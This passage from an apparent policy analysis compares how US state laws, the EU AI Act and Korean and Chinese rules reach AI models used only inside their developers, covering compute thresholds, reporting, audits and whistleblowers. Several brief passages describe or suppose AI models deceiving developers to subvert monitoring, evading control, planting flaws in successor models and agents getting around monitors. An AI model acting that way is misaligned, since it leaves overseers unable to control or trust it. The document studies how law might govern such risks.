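The compute threshold creates a presumption rather than a definition, so a developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model lacks such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities, size and number of users, though the number of users would count for little with an internal model. The Commission can also change the threshold itself.

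The European count is also broader. A recital to the Act includes the computation used for any activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation. If the example model's agents spent their ten weeks writing training data for a successor, that work could count toward the successor's total in Europe. California's text has no such example, and its phrase "computing for the original training run" may not cover that work.

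Compute determines only which tier of the Act a model would be in. Whether internal use brings the model under the Act depends on what counts as placing it on the market or putting it into service.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations of cumulative compute, a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree further limits which models are covered based on how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. The Act defines an AI developer as a business that develops and provides AI, and it covers conduct abroad only if that conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A model used only inside a US company would therefore probably fall outside the law, even if it exceeded the compute threshold.

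### China's test of public offering

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. They set no compute or revenue threshold.

Article 2 expressly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop *or use* the technology without offering services based on it to the public. This is broader than a research exemption, because a Chinese developer could use a model throughout its business, including in product work, without the measures applying. If the company later offered the same model to the public as a chatbot, the measures would apply to the chatbot.

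China's ethics-review measures, in force since December 2023, also cover some development. They require outside expert review of certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. That description was not written with AI research agents in mind and would include them only if read broadly.

### Anthropic's models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates have typically been too high.

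According to a note quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

Anthropic's count may not match California's. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, says it includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN, which removes the most obvious discrepancy. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, describes the figure as compute per training run, whereas California adds the compute of the earlier model that a developer builds on. If a developer trained one model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then used another 7 × 10^25 to build a second model on it, each run would be below 10^26, but the second model's legal total would be 1.4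 × 10^26. The difference could matter because Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep training older base models.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would be a large frontier developer under California's law, but many of its models would not be frontier models.

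Kaplan's statement covers only released models, and Anthropic's strongest model has not been released. The company's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a composite capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. Kaplan confirmed that the internal model with the lowest pretraining loss (the error in predicting text after the first stage of training) is the most capable one Anthropic is using internally. The amount of compute used to train it is not public.

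Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks can still cover models below the compute threshold, though OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the legal definitions. Including a smaller model in a voluntary report does not give a company any legal obligation to the state. Anthropic seems to regard this gap as real, since 机器之心 reports that the company has been calling since June for a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

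### How quickly 10^26 loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical scale on which they could compare models that had taken different tests, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After *t* years, then, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10^26 operations is:

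10^26 ÷ 6^t

| Years after the law sets the line | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At this rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about 15 months. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. By early December 2026, a developer could use roughly 1.2 × 10^25 operations, close to the threshold that Anthropic now proposes, to match a model that had just crossed the law's 10^26 threshold at the signing. The example model is below that threshold at 8 × 10^25 operations, and the compute needed falls from 10^26 to that level in about six and a half weeks.

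The sixfold figure is uncertain, perhaps by a lot. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives a much higher estimate, which would shorten the tenfold fall to seven months. A commenter objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Efficiency may therefore be improving faster than the sixfold figure implies, but larger runs also reduce loss, and scores on the capability index have not accelerated nearly as much.

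A single yearly factor also leaves out differences of scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. A small developer may therefore not get the full sixfold yearly gain.

The strongest models will not necessarily fall below 10^26 operations, because a developer can use efficiency gains to train a better model instead of reducing compute. Nesov argues similarly that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. This is a fair defense of the threshold for now, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the argument would stop holding within months. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its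 research.

### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what else they could use

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in a few lines of arithmetic before training begins. That suits rules about internal use, which may start long before anyone has tested the finished model. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and, under the statute, favor tests that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders can verify it reliably only if they can inspect the developer's records, as the fourfold revision in Nesov's guess illustrates.

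LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments on the expert report that preceded SB 53, argues that thresholds keep regulation proportionate but warns that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. California made updating them harder. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the department, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass a new law to act on them. With a tenfold loss every 15 months, a slow legislative session could use up much of the benefit of an update.

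A capability test would measure the danger more directly. It could also pick up gains from reinforcement learning. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 on the capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. However, a capability test can classify a model only after the model has been trained and tested, and a developer might be tempted to test badly. Kaplan argues that few companies would deliberately make a model look weak on such an index, because a weaker product loses sales and false reporting is easier for auditors to catch. The risk of losing sales is a much weaker deterrent when a model has no customers.

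Lawmakers have also proposed spending thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. Requiring both narrows a law over time, because as computing gets cheaper, more models that meet the compute threshold fall below the cost threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that at least one model had cost $5 million.

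For internal models, a test based on the company seems the better starting point. A company that keeps spending heavily stays in scope even if its training becomes more efficient or it splits its work among several smaller runs. But this test also covers a rich company's harmless models, so the law would need a second test to decide which models deserve attention. Anthropic's proposal is a compromise. Its compute threshold of 10^25 would cover many more models, but only at large developers, and it would start to become outdated immediately, like the current threshold.

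### Where 8 × 10^25 operations falls

The table applies only the threshold tests. It assumes that the example company offers nothing based on the model to anyone.

| Law | Test | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Below the compute line, though the company passes the revenue test |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same lines as California | Same result |
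| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | Above the line, if internal use brings it under the Act |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus conditions on technology and risk | Below the line, and not provided to anyone |
| China, Interim Measures | Service offered to the public in mainland China | Outside, whatever its compute |

A little more than 2 × 10^25 operations of further training would make it a frontier model under California and New York law. The developer had already used about that much compute for reinforcement learning. A company that kept training its research agents while using them could cross the threshold without starting a new model.

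## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has legal duties in California even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. New York and Illinois have adopted most of California's wording, and their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Under all three laws, a large developer must write its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, and send a state agency confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. It does not need state approval before its staff start using a model.

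### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main instrument is the frontier AI framework, a published set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. The table shows the three that most directly concern internal models, followed by the two reporting duties.

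| Provision | What the developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, item 10 | Describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight | No minimum standard |
| Framework, item 4 | Describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company | "Extensively" is undefined |
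| Framework, item 7 | Describe how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | The developer chooses the level of security |
| Internal-use summaries | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state gets no underlying data |
| Incident reports | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Few internal incidents meet the definition |

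The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company set its own standards. A developer can decide how capable a model must be before staff test it for dangerous abilities, what test results are acceptable, and how much to involve outsiders. Once a large developer has published its framework, failing to follow it is a violation, which makes the company's promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise little.

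OpenAI and Anthropic both keep separate documents for their legal duties, and OpenAI's covers internal models only "in some cases". OpenAI's November policy requires alignment tests before internal deployment. If that requirement appears only in the voluntary policy, OpenAI could probably skip the tests without violating the framework that California can enforce.

The law partly closes this gap by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban also applies outside the documents that the law requires. A company that claimed in a voluntary risk report to have run tests it had skipped could therefore be liable for the claim, even if it had no legal duty to run the tests.

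Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A looser rule on internal use could therefore apply for a month before the public learns of it.

### Deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Under California law, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so a company can send an internal model to outside testers without deploying it. A developer must publish a transparency report on a model by the time it deploys it, so a model that stays inside the company does not need one. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report.

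The definition of catastrophic risk is broader, because it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of three things:

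- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

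This definition covers some of the dangers of automated research. If an internal model planted a flaw in its successor, and the successor later escaped control and caused a disaster, the use of the first model would have contributed to an incident involving "a frontier model". The wording does not require the two to be the same model. But the law does not cover acceleration as such. A company could automate its research too quickly for its own staff or the government to keep up, and this might never cause a "single incident".

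A critical safety incident, the kind a developer must report, is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

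Under the first definition, stealing the weights of a company's strongest internal model is not a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. Legislators narrowed the definitions late in the process, limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly.

The definition involving deception is the most useful for internal research agents because it requires no injury. However, it covers only deception, so it would not apply to an agent that openly ignored its restrictions. The developer is also the first to judge whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A company that considers its other safeguards adequate could conclude in good faith that the episode showed no such increase.

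### What "extensively" controls

The word "extensively" appears once in the operative part of SB 53, in the item on reviewing assessments before a company releases a model or uses it internally. It affects only whether the company must have a process for reviewing the risks before internal use begins. The company must describe how it manages risk from internal use, and send summaries to the state, whatever the extent of that use. Kwon and Casper treat the missing definition of "extensively" as the most notable ambiguity in the California and New York laws, but they overstate the word's role when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations.

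That review is still the most valuable of the three duties, since it is the only one that comes early enough to prevent harm. A company can define the term in its framework, and different definitions give very different results. Suppose that 12 of a company's 4,000 employees direct 3,000 research agents. Measured by staff, use of the model is tiny:

12 ÷ 4,000 = 0.3%

Measured by the number of workers, human or artificial, the agents make up over two fifths of the total:

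3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 4,000) ≈ 43%

A company could put off the review indefinitely if it counted employees, but would have to carry it out before scaling up if it counted agents or the share of computing power they used. Counting agents or computing power fits the law's purpose much better, because the danger comes from what the model does and can access, and few people may be involved.

The term "internal use" is also undefined, which could matter more. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a company might argue that agents writing training data or running experiments for the next model count as development rather than use. If that argument succeeded, the internal-use summaries could leave out the work that raises the most concern. The argument is weak for agents that do researchers' ordinary work, but the statute does not rule it out.

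### From January to March

Kwon and Casper's example of a model that is assessed once and then changes daily shows how these provisions work over time. The dates below apply to a large developer with a model above the compute threshold, using the default reporting schedule counted from January 1.

| Date | What the company does | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Assesses the model as a coding assistant without access to internal systems | An assessment that follows the company's own framework |
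| January 12 | Decides to use the model extensively | A review of the assessment and safeguards, as the framework describes |
| February 1–28 | Fine-tunes the model every day and connects it to private code and training systems | Nothing new, unless the framework promises another assessment |
| March 15 | Lets agents launch training runs without approval | Nothing new, with the same exception |
| April 1 | Sends its quarterly summary | A summary of "any assessment", which may be the one from January |

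Small changes add up quickly. If each of February's 28 updates improved the model by 1% on some measure of ability, the total gain would be about 32%:

1.01^28 ≈ 1.32

In this example, a company that reassessed a model only after a single change of 10% or more would never reassess it. The company could avoid this problem by comparing the current model with the last version it assessed, but SB 53 doesn't require that.

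The text is less protective than Kwon and Casper suggest when they attribute the gap to the company's power to decide which modifications are substantial. A framework must explain when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require disclosure, but that clause refers only to the public reports that accompany release. Even if the company called the March version a substantially different model, it would not have to publish anything or tell the state early.

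The ban on misleading statements provides some protection. A company that sent the January results to the state in April as a description of its current model would be taking a legal risk. If it dated the assessment accurately but omitted the later changes, the risk would be smaller, though a prosecutor could still argue that the omission was misleading.

### What the state receives

California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 doesn't specify their length or format, and it doesn't require developers to name the models, attach test results or explain their methods.

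It also does not expressly require the office to review the summaries. The office must review developers' incident reports and may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause that permits this sharing also covers whistleblower reports, but not internal-use summaries. A warning in a summary could therefore stay within the office unless the problem it described also counted as an incident.

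Legislators chose this arrangement. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies' risk assessments of internal models public, according to the September 2025 analysis, but the final amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries. This history qualifies Kwon and Casper's complaint that lawmakers carried the gap over from product regulation without choosing it. The legislature's stated reason, in the enacted law, is that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. That is a fair reason to withhold details of a model's weaknesses, but it does not explain why the state must publish an aggregate account of incidents but not of internal use.

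The IAPS guide to internal-use risk reports proposes a fuller version of these summaries, in a single format for California, New York and the EU. A company would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why it believed the use was safe. To keep the work manageable, the report could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Details about insider threats would go mainly to regulators. The format would fix the timing problem in the January example if the February changes made the model substantially riskier, but companies don't have to use it.

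### Whistleblowers

Employees could give the state information that a summary omits. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague authorized to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

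A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition includes a safety evaluator or an incident manager, but probably excludes a research engineer who works with the agents every day and notices that they are getting around their monitors. Late amendments also removed protections for contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell, 2025).

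The whistleblower protections are substantial for employees who qualify. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Courts can award legal fees and order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

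Employees outside the covered group can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. Their weaker protection matters when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, which is a realistic possibility because SB 53 sets so few fixed standards.

The whistleblower provisions also cover more models than the rest of the law, because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any *foundation* model that a frontier developer builds or uses, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The law could therefore protect an employee who reports a danger from an internal model that the company does not have to mention in its summaries.

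### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to send a required summary, report an incident or follow the company's own framework. The final amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

For the company in the running example, with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is less than half an hour's income:

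$20 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.3 million per hour

$1 million ÷ $2.3 million per hour ≈ 26 minutes

A company that missed four summaries in a year would pay at most $4 million in fines if each counted as one violation. That would hardly deter a company that expected months of faster research in return. A public lawsuit over a broken safety framework would probably deter it more, especially if it was trying to win government contracts or sell shares.

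Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without owing a penalty under that clause.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaces the December 2025 version and was still a few weeks from taking effect in early December 2026.

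The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and, like California's law, leaves "extensively" undefined. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. This gives New York a somewhat better basis for rejecting a vague framework.

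New York's main improvements expand what officials can do. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the internal-use summaries, and developers will need its agreement to submit them on any schedule other than every three months. In California, a developer only has to tell the state which reasonable schedule it has chosen. The New York office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

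From January 1, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. Because the requirement applies to development, it covers large developers that never release a model. But the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not the models the company runs. Kwon and Casper point out that the state will know whom to question but not which systems to ask about. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

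Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The second condition prevents a company from postponing the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

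The office can also write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. It could probably define "extensively", or specify what a summary must contain, without new legislation. The rulemaking power in SB 53 is much narrower and concerns which federal reporting standards can substitute for the state's. If any state clarifies the rules on internal use soon, it will probably be New York.

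New York's law is weaker because it has no whistleblower section and applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A company could avoid the law by training and running an internal model elsewhere and keeping its New York staff from working on or using it.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's disclosure and whistleblower requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements a year later.

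The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its final text, sets no separate start date for the internal-use summaries. On a plain reading, the requirement begins when the act takes effect in 2027, a year before a developer must have the framework describing how it makes the underlying assessments. Developers send the summaries to the state's emergency management agency. As in New York, the agency must agree to any alternative schedule for them, and incident reports are due within 72 hours. Developers must renew their registration every year.

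The most important difference is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and reporting requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

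This lets an outsider compare a company's claims about internal use with its records. In the January example, the auditor could check whether the company's framework included a promise of a new assessment after the February changes and whether staff carried one out. If the framework contained no such promise, the company could pass. The auditor checks compliance and internal controls but does not have to decide whether a model is safe.

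Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". Deployment means release to a third party, so even this law, the strongest of the three, does not make clear how long a company with only internal models would have to keep the report.

The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version that one chamber passed, protects whistleblowers in the same narrow group of employees as California's law and also lets them report to the state agency. Its maximum penalties match New York's, and skipping the audit is a violation.

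| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 for summaries, 2028 for the framework |
| Alternative summary schedule | Developer chooses | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
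| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise finds that they share core requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For internal models, however, enforcement differs greatly despite the similar wording. A company can publish its framework in California with little scrutiny, but an auditor will review the same framework in Illinois, and New York can demand more information by rule. A company that operates in all three states will probably build one compliance system around the strictest requirements.

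### California's first year

A developer that followed the default schedule from January 1 would have sent California three internal-use summaries by early December. The public cannot check whether any company did so, and the law does not require the state to publish a count. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish similar information about whistleblower reports, but neither has to cover the summaries.

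Enforcement has centered on OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

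Once the state has reason to investigate a company, it can subpoena records that SB 53's summaries omit. In this case the reason was an incident that had already become public. The investigation does not establish that SB 53 applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that it did not, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

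In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues see this as a response to a dilemma, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting for proof could leave people exposed to serious harm.

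Three of Singer and colleagues' recommendations bear on internal use. They say California should strengthen the organizations and methods for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. The last is relevant because the most consequential use of a model may happen before release. They also stress deciding early how detailed frameworks must be, because for internal models that level of detail largely determines what the state can enforce.

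Their account describes the purpose of SB 53 better than its treatment of internal models. California has to trust the summaries, because the statute gives the office that receives them no specific power to obtain the underlying evidence. Illinois comes closer to "verify" with its audits. California may gain some expertise, since Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Other contributors have joined companies the law regulates, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI.

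### The example model at 8 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations

At 8 × 10^25 operations, the example model is not a frontier model in any of the three states. The company does not have to cover it in a framework, assess it before use or mention it in a summary. If the model deceived its developers, California law would encourage but not require a report, and Illinois law will do the same.

California's whistleblower protections are the exception. If the company has trained another model above the threshold, it is a frontier developer, and a covered employee could report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model to the Attorney General. If the company has never started training such a model, only general employment law applies.

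If the same model were trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 would cover it because the company also exceeds the revenue threshold. The decision to run thousands of agents should trigger a review under any reasonable definition of "extensively". The company would have to follow whatever its framework required, which could include testing, monitoring or a halt. SB 53 itself does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop the agents.

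The state might not learn about the model while it was running. If the agents worked from July 6 to September 14 and the company sent summaries on July 1 and October 1, the first summary that could cover them would arrive 17 days after they stopped, and it might not identify the model. The state would learn sooner if there were a reportable incident. Otherwise, the Office of Emergency Services would see the summary, the company's staff would see the full assessment, and the public would see only the general framework.

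If the company repeated the project in New York in 2027, it would also have to be on the state's register, and officials could refuse a longer reporting schedule. In Illinois in 2028, an auditor could check afterward whether the company had followed its own rules during those ten weeks.

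## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, the most important duties for a frontier model begin when a company places the model on the market. The rules for AI *systems* also apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Internal research agents are systems that contain a frontier model, and it is unsettled whether using such a system triggers the duties for the model.

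The example model exceeds 10^25 operations, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply if the Act covers the model. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. The company would have to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

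### Models, systems and "own use"

Article 2 sets the scope of the Act, and Article 3 defines the terms.

| Term | Meaning | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) and (10) | First supplying something for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Systems and general-purpose models |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | Supplying something for first use to whoever will operate it, or for the company's "own use in the Union" | Systems only |

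A company's home country makes no difference under either rule, so an American developer can be covered.

Research agents probably count as AI systems. The European Commission explains that an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with some form of interface, which makes it a system. If a company lets its European staff use such agents, it has arguably put a system into service in the EU.

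That alone would achieve little, because the Act's main duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses, and AI research is not one of them. The duties to look for dangerous capabilities apply to models rather than systems, and only if the company has placed the model on the market.

### Recital 97

Recital 97 links the two rules. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but do not let them override an article. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces most of the relevant passage, which makes these points in order:

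1. The duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places the model on the market.
2. If a company builds its own model into its own system, and sells that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
3. The duties do not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
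4. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
5. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

The exception in the third point applies only if the internal use is not "essential" to a product and does not affect people's rights. Agents that analyze customers' data could affect those rights. It is harder to say whether AI research is essential to a product. A developer could argue that its current chatbot would run without the agents working on the next one. That argument is weaker at a company like OpenAI, whose agents were doing about three days of research work for every day of human research by August.

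The fourth point may make the exception irrelevant for frontier models. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treated it as a third condition, under which a company can use the internal-process exception only if the model has no systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, are less explicit. One paragraph repeats the rule about a company's own system without stating any exception. Another gives examples of placing a model on the market, including using one for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Because this example does not mention systemic risk, a developer could infer that other internal processes are exempt however capable the model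 is, though this would contradict the Commission's earlier answer.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on them.

### The two research exemptions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption ends when staff start using the system or model for real work, at least if internal use counts as putting it into service. Stix and colleagues conclude that the Act could apply to a system that creates value for its developer by helping to build its successors. But it can be hard to tell when real work starts, and a company might describe weeks of productive use as testing.

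Article 2(6) matters more for internal research models because it has no such end point. It exempts systems and models that a company builds and puts to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Recital 25 uses similar words, and Stix and colleagues object that a recital cannot override the Act's binding rules on scope. That objection does not rule out the exemption in Article 2(6), because the article is itself binding.

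*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026), a legal commentary, argues that the exemption in Article 2(6) covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also helps the legal department would therefore not qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8).

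The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. This suggests two tests, scale and purpose. Training a model to have a flaw so that the flaw can be studied would be scientific. Finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Thousands of agents working on the next commercial model would be product-oriented in both scale and purpose.

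Pistillo concedes that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Very large projects can be scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific without mentioning scale. Purpose is an equally unclear test, because a learning method discovered in basic research may end up in the next product. The phrase "AI systems or AI models" also creates a difficulty, because a company could put an ordinary general-purpose model into a system built only for research and claim the exemption for the system.

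### The best argument on each side

The strongest argument that the Act covers a model used to automate AI research combines these rules:

1. The agents and the software around them form an AI system.
2. The developer puts that system into service when its staff in the EU begin using it.
3. Under Recital 97, the developer has then placed the model on the market too.
4. The internal-process exception does not help, because the model has systemic risk or because the research is essential to the company's products.
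5. The research is meant to improve products, so Article 2(6) does not exempt it.

Pistillo considers this route more persuasive than a second one, which extends "placing on the market" to any use in the company's own business. The second route would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. Pistillo also warns that if internal general-purpose models were exempt, the Act would oddly apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialized models but not to those built on the most dangerous models.

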